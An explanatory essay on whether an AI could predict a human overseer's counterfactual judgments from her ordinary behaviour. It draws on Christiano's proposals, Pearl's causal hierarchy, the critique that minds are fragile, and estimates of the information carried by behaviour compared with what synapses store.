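# Predicting what a person would do from what they actually do, by modelling them as a physical system

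## Actual behaviour, counterfactual behaviour and three ways to model a person

People often predict what someone would do in a situation new to that person, based on what they have seen of the person and what they know about people in general. How far such prediction can go is an open question in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. The strong form of the question is whether a sufficiently capable reasoner, human or machine, could infer enough about someone's brain from their ordinary actions to predict how they would respond in situations that never arise.

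Suppose a woman is the overseer of a machine that moves goods around a warehouse, meaning that the machine is supposed to follow her judgment. Cameras and microphones record her all day as she walks the aisles, signs for deliveries, argues with a driver and tells a new colleague to be careful with some boxes. In the same day the machine forms several thousand small plans, and nobody shows her most of them. Her actual behaviour is what she does in situations that occur. Her counterfactual behaviour is what she would do, or would have done, in situations that do not occur, and it includes what she would have said about the plans she never saw.

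Alignment theorists have practical reasons for wanting to know what she would have answered if asked. The researcher Paul Christiano set them out in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, a website that collected writing on alignment. Human time is expensive and people reply slowly: a machine may settle in seconds what would take her an hour to think through. If the machine could act on the answer she would have given, one person could oversee thousands of machines while carefully reviewing only a few decisions a day. The machine could even predict the answer she would reach after long reflection, which a working warehouse has no time for. Christiano's other reason is that nobody can write down everything a machine ought to care about. A machine following a rule to buy any asset whose price should rise tomorrow might try to buy one that is frozen, or make a purchase that is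 unethical or legally fraught. A person who saw the case would object at once. He also thinks that a sophisticated system might need very few direct observations of her. Someone who hears her ask for care with the boxes will expect her to object to any plan that involves dropping them, without needing many examples of dropped boxes to learn from.

### The policy and the sample

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting over time, everything an agent would do is called its policy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) introduces the policy to specify how an agent behaves "in any possible situation" and defines it as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. A history lists everything the agent has done and perceived so far. In symbols, a policy is π : (A × E)* → ΔA, where A is the set of actions, E is the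 set of percepts, the star means finite sequences of any length, and ΔA is the set of probability distributions over actions. This definition is still standard, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses it unchanged. In both works, a percept includes a numerical reward. For a person, one can drop the reward and treat whatever reaches her senses as the percept.

The function takes the whole history, not just the latest input, because a person may answer the same question differently the week after an accident. It also covers every history that never happens. A deterministic policy gives a single action probability 1 for each history, but a person's policy need not be deterministic. They might approve a borderline plan six times out of ten.

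Actual behaviour is a very small sample of such a function. Suppose a person's life consisted only of rounds in which she was asked one of two questions and answered yes or no. Each round could go four ways, so twenty rounds would allow 4²⁰ possible histories, more than a trillion, and she would live through one. At each point in that history she gives only one response, so an observer sees a single draw from her probabilities and can't observe the probabilities directly.

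The sample is also unrepresentative, because her surroundings and her own earlier choices affect which histories come about. An overseer who never lets anyone stack pallets above shoulder height will rarely face a toppled stack, so there will be little record of how she would handle one. Emergencies are rare in any case. As Arbital notes, unanticipated possibilities grow more extreme as a system's range of actions widens, so the plans on which her judgment matters most may be the ones least like anything in the recordings.

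### Three kinds of model

A reasoner needs a model of her to infer the rest of the policy from the sample. Suppose that, late in the evening, the machine is considering sliding sealed cartons down a chute onto a padded floor instead of carrying them one at a time, and needs to predict what she would say.

A behavioural model extends patterns in her past behaviour without describing what causes them. She vetoed all forty plans in the log in which a box left the machine's grip. The chute plan has the same feature, so the reasoner predicts a veto.

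A goal model starts from what she wants, what she believes and how she chooses. She wants the goods intact and the shift finished on time, she believes the padding is thick enough, and she generally takes the quicker of two safe options. The reasoner now predicts that she would approve.

With a physical model, the reasoner predicts her answer from the state and workings of her brain and body. She has been on her feet for eleven hours, and she would hear the question over the noise of a forklift. The reasoner traces the effect of the sound from her ear through her brain to the muscles of her mouth, and predicts that she would curtly ask to leave it until tomorrow. That reply was in neither the log of vetoes nor the list of her goals. A perfect physical model would predict lapses, moods and slips of the tongue as well as considered judgments, which may be more than the machine's designer wants.

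Two of these kinds have a long history in philosophy. Daniel Dennett called prediction from physical constitution the physical stance. *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, quotes his definition, which bases such predictions on "the actual state of the particular system" and whatever we know of the laws of nature. The notes add that predicting a chess computer this way would be possible in principle but an enormous task. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* extends the point to human beings, assuming physicalism, the view that everything about a person is physical. Saying that such prediction is possible in principle is a claim about what the physical facts determine, and it leaves open how anyone would obtain those facts.

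The goal model comes from what Dennett called the intentional stance. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains that any object counts as an intentional system, whether or not it really has beliefs, if we can usefully predict it by assuming that it will behave rationally. A goal model of a person doesn't have to assume that she will behave rationally, because it includes an account of how she chooses, which can allow for bad choices.

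Reasoners who use different kinds of model can agree for years and then disagree about what happens in a new situation. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks up its moves in a stored table. The other uses minimax, which searches the possible continuations for the move with the best guaranteed result. Both can play perfectly under the usual rules. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax player is still optimal, but the lookup player keeps filling rows and loses to almost anybody. A reasoner with a goal model would predict the minimax player's new moves but be wrong about the lookup player, and a reasoner with a behavioural model would do the reverse. A reasoner with a physical model of each program would be right about both, because the table and the search are different mechanisms,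 and someone who looked inside could see which one was there.

### Three kinds of question

"What would she do if X?" can mean at least three things, and the answers can differ widely for the same person. The computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrates the three meanings with a garden sprinkler in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*. Would the pavement be slippery if we find the sprinkler off? Would it be slippery if we make sure the sprinkler is off? And would it have been slippery had the sprinkler been off, given that it is in fact on and the pavement is not slippery? Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe these three levels as seeing, doing and imagining.

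In the warehouse, let X be a warning light on the overseer's console (1 for on, 0 for off) and let Y be her verdict on a plan (1 for a veto, 0 for approval). Suppose half of all plans are dangerous. The light comes on for nine in ten of the dangerous plans and for one in ten of the safe ones. She vetoes every dangerous plan and no safe one, and she ignores the light. The reasoner knows all this but cannot see whether a particular plan is dangerous.

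The conditional question is what she will do given that the light comes on. When the light is on, nine in ten plans are dangerous, so she will veto the plan with probability 0.9. Statisticians write this as P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.9.

An intervention sets one variable from outside while leaving the mechanisms that respond to it unchanged. Here the light is wired permanently on, so it no longer indicates whether a plan is dangerous. Half the plans are still dangerous, and she vetoes half, so P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5, where "do" marks that somebody set X. Anyone who had read the 0.9 as the effect of the light would wrongly expect her to veto 90% of the plans. Pearl makes the same point about a falling barometer, which is a good guide to rain until somebody artificially controls the air pressure around it.

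A retrospective counterfactual concerns what she would have done if something different had happened. Yesterday the light stayed off and she approved a plan. The probability that she would have vetoed it had the light been on is zero, because her approval shows that the plan was safe, and she approves safe plans whatever the light does. This is written P(Y₁=1 | X=0, Y=0) = 0, where Y₁ is her verdict with the light set to 1. The three questions about the same overseer and light therefore have different answers: 0.9, 0.5 and 0.

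Everyday language subtly distinguishes the conditional question from the retrospective one. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a well-known pair of sentences. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". When we judge the first sentence, we keep the fact that Kennedy was killed and add the information that Oswald didn't do it. For the second, we imagine going back and rerunning history with Oswald refraining, which leaves open whether Kennedy is killed.

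People, unlike sprinklers, can learn that someone is intervening and react to that knowledge. Pearl's chapter gives the example of price controls. Consumers who learn that a government has fixed a price start hoarding because they expect shortages, so an economist has to include those expectations in the equations to get the right answer. Likewise, an overseer who finds out that an engineer is working the light at random receives that information as a second input, in addition to the light. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, grant that real interventions may have unintended side effects, but defend ideal interventions as a useful abstraction, like the derivative in calculus, and a basis for analysing messier ones.

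Which question an AI system should answer about its overseer depends on when it asks. Before the machine acts, "what would she say if I showed her this plan?" is a question about an intervention, because someone or something would have to show her the plan. Suppose instead that a crate has already fallen, and an investigator wants to know whether she would have stopped the plan had the machine consulted her. That question is retrospective, and what she actually did that afternoon becomes evidence. *Learning Counterfactual Outcomes Under Rank Preservation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between interventional queries, which use only what was known before the treatment, and retrospective queries, which also use the outcome that followed.

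That extra evidence makes the retrospective question especially hard to test. Shpitser and Pearl point out that the evidence contradicts the supposed action, so no experiment can set up both. For example, nobody can give a patient a treatment and also withhold it from the same patient. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the probability that patients who died untreated would have lived with the treatment. The expression for this probability refers to two worlds, one in which they had the treatment and one in which they did not, so it cannot be written in the language of observation or of intervention, each of which can describe only one world.

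### Pearl's three steps

Pearl's method answers a retrospective question using a model and evidence about what happened. The model must have observed variables, hidden background variables, an equation that determines each observed variable from its causes, and a probability distribution over the hidden variables.

1. Infer the hidden state. Use the evidence e to update the probabilities of the hidden variables U, from P(u) to P(u | e). Pearl calls this abduction.
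2. Change the input. Delete the equation that normally determines X and put the supposed value in its place. This step is the action.
3. Recompute. Run the altered model forward with the updated hidden state and read off Y. This is the prediction.

To answer the question about yesterday's plan, we inferred from her approval that the plan was safe, supposed that the light had been on, and applied her rule for judging plans. Under that rule, she would still have approved.

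Counterfactual predictions require the hidden state, represented by the background variable U, to be the same in the factual and the counterfactual world. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) states this as a separate requirement, in addition to those for ordinary predictions about interventions. The paper adds that U must include all the pre-existing quantities that, together with X, totally determine the outcome, and that such a collection may be hard to comprehend, let alone specify. For a person, U would include at least the relevant state of her brain at that moment. A physical model is an attempt to describe that state, a goal model replaces it with a short summary, and a behavioural model has no equivalent of U unless somebody adds one.

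### Two people whom no experiment on the input can tell apart

An example shows what goes wrong when a model leaves out the hidden state. Let M be a hidden state in a person's head that is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that nobody can observe, and let X be an input of 0 or 1 that an experimenter chooses. Person A responds Y = M, and person B responds Y = M xor X, which is 1 when M and X differ and 0 when they match.

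| Hidden coin M | Input X | A's response | B's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can treat the coin as a mood. A is in a yes mood or a no mood and ignores the input. B is either compliant and returns the input, or contrary and returns its opposite. Each responds 1 half the time, whether the input X is 0 or 1. An experimenter who tosses a fresh coin for each trial will get the same input and response statistics from both, even over a million trials and however she chooses the inputs.

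Suppose that on one occasion X was 0 and the response was 1. For both A and B, M must have been 1 (for B, because 1 xor 0 is 1). If X had been 1 and M had stayed the same, A would certainly still have responded 1, but B would certainly have responded 0, because 1 xor 1 is 0.

Pearl's chapter gives a medical example of essentially the same pair of models. In a very large trial, half the treated patients die, and so do half the untreated patients. In one model, the treatment affects nobody. In the other, half the patients die if and only if treated, and the rest recover if and only if treated. Suppose Joe took the treatment and died. Without it, he would still have died under the first model, but would certainly have lived under the second. Both models predict the same trial results, so even unlimited trial data could not show which is right.

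The ambiguity can extend well beyond a single bit. In *The Causal Description Gap*, Emadi (2026) takes m independent copies of the same pair and leaves it unknown, for each copy, whether the output follows the hidden coin alone or the coin xor the input. This gives 2ᵐ models that agree on the result of every experiment in which someone fixes some of the variables, but all differ in their retrospective counterfactuals. Thirty such inputs would leave over a billion candidate models of the person. The construction is a deliberate worst case, and how often real minds behave like it is an empirical question. There is a separate body of results on what can close the gap and under which assumptions.

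If the coin is flipped anew each time, A and B also have the same policy, because each responds 1 with probability one half after every history. So a reasoner could know a person's complete policy, including its entries for histories that never occur, and still be unable to say what she would have done yesterday. This doesn't matter for the forward-looking question, because before the coin is flipped, "one half" is the best available answer for both A and B. A machine predicting what its overseer would say if it asked her now therefore doesn't need to tell them apart.

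If the hidden state lasts, however, the counterfactual can be tested. Suppose the coin is tossed once and its result stays fixed. After seeing X = 0 and Y = 1, the experimenter asks again with X = 1, and A gives 1 while B gives 0. Their policies now differ, because a policy takes the earlier exchange into account, and the claim about what would have happened has become a prediction that anyone can check. Pearl reads counterfactuals in general this way, as claims that certain mechanisms persist over time. An overseer's dislike of high stacks presumably persists for years, so if it decided yesterday's verdict, another question today can reveal it. But whatever tipped her decision on a close call may have been gone within a second, and in that case later observation can't recover it.

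## The argument that ordinary behaviour is enough

Christiano had earlier wanted to infer a whole person from a record of behaviour. In 2012 he was trying to define, in mathematics, a goal that a powerful AI could pursue without disaster. He took up an approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. *Indirect normativity*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. This avoids having to list everything that is valuable, but the person whose conclusions the AI should adopt must still be specified as exactly as the rest of the mathematics, and nobody can write out arain's full description.

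In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), Christiano proposed defining a person by their behaviour. Somebody puts a volunteer in a box and records what goes in and what comes out. The volunteer's mathematical stand-in is "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior", as he put it in a later comment that appears in *Human Minds are Fragile*, an essay critical of the idea. In such formal work, "simplest" usually means the shortest computer program that would have turned the recorded inputs into the recorded outputs. Countless programs fit the record equally well, so the method uses a simplicity prior to choose among them, which is a rule that gives shorter descriptions of the data more initial probability.

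According to *Superintelligence 21*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the stand-in, a virtual human, then gets a large amount of computing power and the ability to make virtual copies of himself, and the AI adopts whatever value function he reports. The notes describe the original recording as high-resolution data about a real human, which is much more than a day of someone's remarks.

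A definition like this can be exact even if nobody can carry it out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticises the proposal, compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to write down but hopeless to compute exactly. Mathematicians can still estimate n very well without counting the primes, and the hope was that an AI could similarly reason about what the virtual human would report without simulating him for centuries. Christiano claimed only that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without caveats. He didn't think he had solved the problem of controlling AI. Other writers have used the same approach. In *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* (the letters stand for question-answer counterfactual interval),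 the AI weighs hypotheses about the whole world by their simplicity and inserts into each one a question that nobody actually asked.

In his later essay on overseers, Christiano relies on much less evidence. In his example, a warehouse overseer's single remark, "Please be careful with those boxes", is enough to predict that she would object to dropping them. This prediction has to draw on general knowledge of people, whereas the prediction about the volunteer in the box uses a long, detailed record and a simplicity prior. Christiano adds that the overseer and the machines still need some contact or common understanding, and that a weak system may have to consult her regularly.

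### Five premises

Both proposals move from what a person did to what the same person would do. Spelled out, that inference needs five premises.

1. The mechanism that produces the person's ordinary actions would also produce the response in question.
2. Ordinary actions, together with background knowledge about people and brains, narrow down the candidates for that mechanism.
3. The candidates that remain agree, at least roughly, about the case in question.
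4. Someone can state that case as an input to the person.
5. The reasoner can compute the prediction.

If all five premises hold, the reasoner can predict the response. They don't need to find out exactly which brain the person has, because the third premise requires the candidates to agree only on the case at hand. Two candidate brains may differ about music, fire drills and the afterlife and still produce the same response to a chute.

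The premises can fail separately. The second is false if behaviour carries too little information about its causes. The third fails for retrospective questions about the two people with the hidden coin. Christiano (2011) raised a concern about the fourth in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warning that the shortest description of a person's behaviour might describe the entire universe, with no separate part that stands for the person. If tracing a brain cell by cell takes too many resources, the fifth premise may depend on replacing the physical model with a goal model. Most readers accept the first premise without scrutiny, but it needs some qualification.

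### What one remark about boxes is worth

When the remaining candidates don't quite agree, the reasoner can weigh them. Let D be the record of the person's behaviour, x the case, r a response and b a candidate brain. Then

P(r | x, D) = Σ_b P(b | D) × P(r | x, b).

The probability of a response is a sum over candidate brains. Each term is the probability that the candidate is the right one, given the record, times the probability that it would respond that way. Bayes' rule gives the first factor, P(b | D), which is proportional to P(b), the candidate's probability before the record, times P(D | b), the probability of the record if that candidate is right. We treat x as an intervention because the machine's decision to show the person a plan is no evidence about her brain, so it doesn't change the weights P(b | D).

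For simplicity, this example assumes that only three things could explain the overseer's remark about the boxes. She may want to protect the contents, she may dislike the noise of boxes hitting concrete, or she may be repeating a rule from her training regardless of what is in the box. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of the remark | Posterior | Objects to dropping a full box | Objects to dropping an empty box |
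|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects the contents | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Dislikes the noise | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Repeats a rule | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Multiplying each prior by the chance of the remark gives 0.30, 0.06 and 0.12. Dividing by their total, 0.48, gives the posteriors. The predictions are then

- full box: 0.625 × 0.95 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 0.91
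- empty box: 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.375

After a single sentence from her, the reasoner can be fairly sure that she would object to dropping a full box, even without knowing why she spoke, because all three explanations lead to that prediction. They lead to different predictions about the empty box, and the reasoner has little evidence for choosing among them.

Using the priors instead of the posteriors gives 0.895 for the full box and 0.47 for the empty one, so her remark raised the first prediction by only about one percentage point. But the example assumed from the start that she had some reason to object, and a real listener can't assume that. Suppose we add a fourth possibility, that she doesn't care what happens to boxes, and give it half of the prior probability, with the other three sharing the rest in the same proportions as before. Suppose also that a person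 who doesn't care would object to dropping any box one time in twenty, and would make the remark one time in fifty. The remark then raises the prediction for the full box from about 0.47 to 0.87, because indifferent people would rarely make it.

This is roughly how Christiano expected a small amount of evidence to be enough. The reasoner already knows what kinds of people there are and what each kind tends to say, so one observation identifies the kind. This also means that the reasoner's errors about people in general become errors about her. If the machine had learned its priors from warehouses where everyone shouts about noise, it would confidently expect objections to dropping empty boxes too.

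More ordinary behaviour can settle the open case if its probability differs enough across the three explanations. Suppose that a colleague drops an empty box that afternoon in front of the overseer, and she says nothing. Her silence had a probability of 0.9 if she cares about contents, 0.1 if she dislikes noise and 0.2 if she is repeating a rule. The posteriors become 0.9, 0.02 and 0.08, and the chance that she would object if the machine dropped an empty box falls to about 0.17 (assuming that she holds machines and colleagues to the same standard). Another hundred remarks about being careful with full boxes would have helped much less, because the explanations differ only slightly in how often they lead her to make such remarks.

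The predicted probability of 0.375 that she would object to dropping an empty box comes partly from the reasoner's uncertainty about which of three candidate explanations describes her. Under one she rarely objects, and under the other two she nearly always does, so the figure doesn't mean she is undecided. Variance, which is p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, can be used to separate the reasoner's uncertainty about her from her own inconsistency. For the empty box it is about 0.234. If the reasoner learned which explanation was true, the variance would drop on average to about 0.108, so more than half of the uncertainty comes from not knowing her well enough. For the full box the variance is about 0.085, and 0.081 of it would remain, because the reasoner already knows almost everything about her that matters to that prediction and the remaining uncertainty comes from her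 inconsistency.

### Learning, mood and noise

The first premise seems hard to deny, because the same brain that produced the overseer's remark about the boxes would produce her answer to a question about the chute. But "the mechanism" might mean only her brain as it is this afternoon, or it might also include the processes by which her brain changes. The premise requires the second meaning more often than it first seems to.

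The essay *Human Fine-Tuning* describes how much experience can change people: we learn and forget, pick up addictions and traumas, build and lose habits, and end up with different personalities. Suppose the machine has to predict what the overseer would say about the chute next month if a carton had injured a colleague in the meantime. Her policy also covers histories with an accident, so learning is compatible with the first premise, but it makes the modelling harder. A model that captured all of her present dispositions but none of the ways she learns would fit today's recordings perfectly and get next month wrong. An uneventful day also shows very little about how she would react to an accident, so the reasoner has to rely on how accidents generally affect people.

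Being asked a question also affects her. The machine forms several thousand plans a day, and a prediction of what she would say about one of them normally assumes that she is shown only that one. If the machine actually showed her all of them, she would be numb by the hundredth and might approve the rest to be rid of them. A machine that acts on thousands of predicted answers is combining responses from thousands of separate hypothetical afternoons, in each of which she is fresh and hears only one question. Each prediction can be right even though she could not give all those answers in a single day.

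Mood and bodily state raise a similar problem over a shorter time. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* reports that hunger makes its writer less charitable and less clear-headed, so a model of his moral judgment might do well to leave hunger out. Yet the paper also holds that the capacity to go hungry is part of the empathy on which people's ethical beliefs rest, so perhaps the model should include hunger but make no decisions while hungry. It concludes that anyone who builds such a model makes a moral choice with every decision about what to include. That is a serious objection if the model's verdicts are to serve as the standard of right and wrong, but a smaller one if the model is only meant to predict. The overseer at nine in the morning and the overseer after eleven hours on her feet are both physical systems with definite dispositions, and a reasoner can predict either once somebody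 has chosen which one the question is about. If nobody chooses, the reasoner can at best average over her moods, and the average may not match how she would act in any of them.

Noise is different, because rewording the question cannot remove it. Nerve cells vary in their response to the same stimulus, and some of that variation may affect the verdict. In a simple model, the overseer adds up the considerations for and against objecting, her nerve cells add a normally distributed random disturbance, and she objects if the total is above zero. If the considerations favour an objection by three standard deviations of the disturbance, she objects 99.9% of the time and the noise rarely matters. If they favour it by a quarter of a standard deviation, she objects 60% of the time. A reasoner with a perfect model of her considerations should then predict a 60% chance of an objection, and if it has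 to name a single answer, it will be wrong 40% of the time. More recordings of her behaviour would confirm the 60% figure but would not help it predict individual verdicts more accurately.

So the reasoner can predict only a distribution of responses when the considerations are closely balanced and nothing it can observe determines which way the disturbance will push. This holds whether the disturbance is truly random or follows from the positions of molecules that no camera can see. A distribution is usually enough for a machine deciding what to do next. If there is a 99.9% chance that the person would reject its plan, the machine should drop it. If the chance is 60%, she could go either way, which is also useful to know. How many of a real person's judgments are this closely balanced is an empirical question.

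The chance of error also grows with the length of the conversation. If a conversation contains a hundred small choices and the reasoner has a 99% chance of predicting each one correctly, its chance of predicting the whole sequence is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming that the errors are independent. Over a thousand such choices, the chance is about four in a hundred thousand. Predicting where the conversation ends may be far easier than predicting its course, since many different conversations can reach the same conclusion. Someone haggling over a used car may say many different things and still refuse to pay more than the price she had in mind.

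### Years of reflection

The 2012 proposal stretches the first premise much further than the warehouse example does. It concerns what a person would conclude after what the blog post describes as centuries of reflection on the nature of the good. The brain is still that of the volunteer in the box only for the first thousandth of a second of that process. By the time it reports a value function, it has had centuries of experiences that no human being has ever had, and none of the recorded actions came from a brain in that state.

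In one sense the premise survives, because the process starts from the volunteer's brain and each state leads to the next by the same rules that applied during the recording. The volunteer's policy therefore has an entry for this history. But the recording constrains that entry only through a very long chain. The reasoner has to know how the volunteer learns, how that learning changes the way they learn later, and so on for hundreds of subjective years, and a small error near the start may or may not die out. The rules also can't stay entirely the same, because a human brain left alone for three centuries would age and die. Whoever designs the imaginary environment has to suspend ageing, and a person who doesn't age already differs from the one who was recorded.

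*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* makes this a central objection. It expects the final values to depend strongly on implementation decisions, such as how long the simulation runs and whether the environment includes occasional stressful events. The paper argues that the proposal replaces the question of what is right and wrong, which people have thought about for thousands of years, with the question of how long to run the simulation, which nobody has strong intuitions about. It allows that the model's moral philosophy might eventually settle on the same views wherever it started.

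If there is such a beacon, a rough model of the volunteer would predict the same final values as an exact one, because the outcome depends so little on who the volunteer is. Without a beacon, the outcome depends on details of the starting state, the environment and chance, so the reasoner can at best give a wide distribution over final values. Nobody has watched a person reflect for centuries, so we can't tell from observation which is closer to the truth. This problem doesn't arise when the warehouse machine predicts her answer to a question about the chute, because answering takes a few seconds and leaves her much as she was. An hour of thought is closer to that case than to centuries of reflection, but a decade probably isn't.

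### The objection that minds are fragile

Another worry is that the model of the brain may itself be wrong, even when the question is short. *Human Minds are Fragile* starts from the view, common in alignment, that human value is fragile: an almost correct specification of what people value may still lead to terrible results. The essay claims that brains are fragile in the same way. A small dose of LSD can convince someone that they can fly, and removing part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, makes a person's moral judgments startlingly utilitarian. If such small changes transform behaviour, a simulated brain with a small mistake in it may behave like a different person, or not like a person at all. Finding the simplest description of a brain that still behaves like the real one could therefore be as hard as teaching an AI human values directly, which is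 the task the description was meant to avoid.

Readers disputed some of the essay's evidence. The essay mentions magnetic tampering with the amygdalas, two small brain structures involved in fear and aggression, as a way to produce a would-be serial killer. One commenter replied that even if many serial killers have damaged amygdalas, it doesn't follow that most people with such damage are serial killers. Another said that magnetic stimulation reliably causes finger twitches and brief loss of speech, but that knowing where a patient's brain lesion is helps very little in predicting how that patient will behave. This last point should trouble both critics and defenders of the original argument, because it weakens the claim that small changes have known, dramatic effects and also shows how far general knowledge of brains is from predicting one person in an unusual condition.

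In his reply, Christiano accepts that a slightly wrong simulation will make bad predictions, but argues that this fragility makes a person easier to specify. If every small mistake makes the simulated person behave strangely, observations of the real person will quickly rule out the mistaken models. He adds that flipping random bits in a computer's memory will ruin whatever it is doing, but that this is no obstacle to predicting the computer unless one expects somebody to flip the bits.

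The reply can be strong even when the two models rarely differ. Suppose a faulty model gives the same probabilities as the accurate one for 99 ordinary actions in every hundred. On the hundredth, the person has two possible responses, and the accurate model gives the first a probability of 0.9 while the faulty model gives it 0.1. The first response multiplies the odds in favour of the accurate model by nine, and the second divides them by nine. A thousand actions include about ten such occasions, and the person will typically make the first response on nine of them. The odds in favour of the accurate model therefore grow by a factor of 9⁸, or about 43 million. A few days of observation are thus enough to expose a fault that distorts only one ordinary action in a hundred.

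But a fault might affect only how the person would respond to a fire. On a day without fires, the two models assign the same probability to everything that happens, so the odds between them don't change, however many actions are observed. The essay's example of the prefrontal cortex may be closer to this kind of fault. If an error in that part of the model shows mainly in moral dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, watching a supervisor sign for deliveries will not reveal it. Christiano's reply therefore works against faults that disturb everyday behaviour, but not against faults that show only in rare situations. The example of LSD makes fragility look more alarming for a modeller than it is, because LSD upsets nearly everything a person does, and a model that had gone wrong in that way would be found out quickly.

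The reply also depends on an accurate model being among the candidates. If every candidate contains some small mistake, extreme fragility would be as bad as described in the essay, because the observations would rule out all of them. Even if an accurate model is among the candidates, it still has to be found. If nearly accurate models fail as badly as hopeless ones, each failure gives no hint about what to try next.

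Real brains seem to tolerate some kinds of disturbance, and one commenter on the essay found their resilience surprising. People lose nerve cells, run fevers and drink coffee, and their friends still recognise them. Most small errors in a model may have similarly minor effects. Linssen and Koene's *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* treats the level of detail an emulation needs as an engineering question. A brain's state includes ion concentrations, receptor densities and much else besides the wiring, and recording all of it takes considerable resources, so the paper proposes using tests of function to decide how much to include. Like ordinary behaviour, these tests can show that a detail is dispensable only for the functions they cover, although testers can choose to include unusual situations, such as a fire drill.

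Suppose a modeller is unsure about some detail of the overseer's brain. If the detail affects what she does on ordinary days, the modeller can learn it from the recordings. If it affects neither her ordinary actions nor her answer about the chute, the modeller can get it wrong without harm. The dangerous details are those that alter her answer but not her ordinary actions. To reduce the harm they do, Christiano also suggests giving the AI an instruction such as "do whatever it is that people want", so that the model's output can be a recommendation to ask people when the time comes. A model can be wrong about many of her opinions and still correctly predict that she would want the machine to ask before it does something drastic. Most of the candidate models that fit an ordinary day's recordings probably give that same prediction, much as they did for the full box.

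## What behaviour and general knowledge of brains reveal

Ordinary actions can narrow down the candidate brains only if they carry enough information to tell the candidates apart. We measure this information in bits. One bit is what we learn from a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely, so n bits can pick out one candidate from at most 2ⁿ equally likely ones. Even the most capable reasoner cannot exceed this limit. Comparing the bits in a person's behaviour with the bits in their brain therefore gives a rough idea of how much an observer could learn.

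### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits of information a second. They base this on how many different actions a person could take in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typing carries about 10 bits a second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder took about 5.5 seconds to memorise one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, which is about 12 bits a second.

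The rates in their survey range from about 5 bits a second, for memorising binary digits and for simple choices in the laboratory, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated a narrower capacity, that of selecting and prioritising what the mind processes, at 3 to 4 bits a second.

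At 10 bits a second, 16 waking hours come to 576,000 bits, about the size of a small photograph. Fifty years of such days come to about 10¹⁰ bits, or 1.3 gigabytes.

A brain can store far more. Much of what it has learned is generally thought to lie in the strengths of its synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes signals to another. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how finely a brain sets these strengths. They studied the hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, in three rats, and looked for pairs of synapses in which the same nerve fibre touched the same branch of the same receiving cell. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain adjusts them. They measured the synapses' sizes, which closely track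 their strengths. Within the 17 pairs they found, size typically varied by only about 8%, while across all the synapses it varied by a factor of 60. That range has room for about 26 distinguishable strengths, so one synapse can store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26).

Zheng and Meister use a round figure of 10¹⁴ synapses for the human brain. At 4.7 bits per synapse, recording all the synaptic strengths would take about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, some 45,000 times as many as the fifty years of behaviour contain. If every combination of strengths were equally likely initially, a perfect reasoner with the whole fifty-year record would still lack more than 99.99% of the information needed to specify the strengths.

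Both totals are rough. Bartol and colleagues studied tiny pieces of one region of the rat brain, and human synapses may differ. Published counts of human neurons and synapses also vary widely, as Nowinski notes in *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024). A full description would have to include which neurons each synapse connects as well as its strength. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ can take up to 37 bits, many more than recording a synapse's strength takes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* sets separate limits on how much a synapse can store in its strength and in its location.

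The behavioural total also leaves things out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder, or blinking between two keystrokes, doesn't change the text and so doesn't count towards the 10 bits. A camera would record both, and some of these variations carry information about the brain. If the overseer pauses before saying "fine", the decision was probably close. But to provide as much information as her synapses hold, her behaviour would have to carry about 450,000 bits a second about their strengths for all fifty years.

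In other ways 10 bits a second is an overestimate. Zheng and Meister think people need that rate only in the most demanding situations. Much of the information in someone's behaviour also comes from their surroundings. A typist copying a manuscript produces 10 bits a second, but a watcher who already has the manuscript learns almost nothing about the typist from the text, apart from the typing errors. Similarly, when the overseer reads out the number on a delivery note, the watcher learns mostly the number and little about the overseer.

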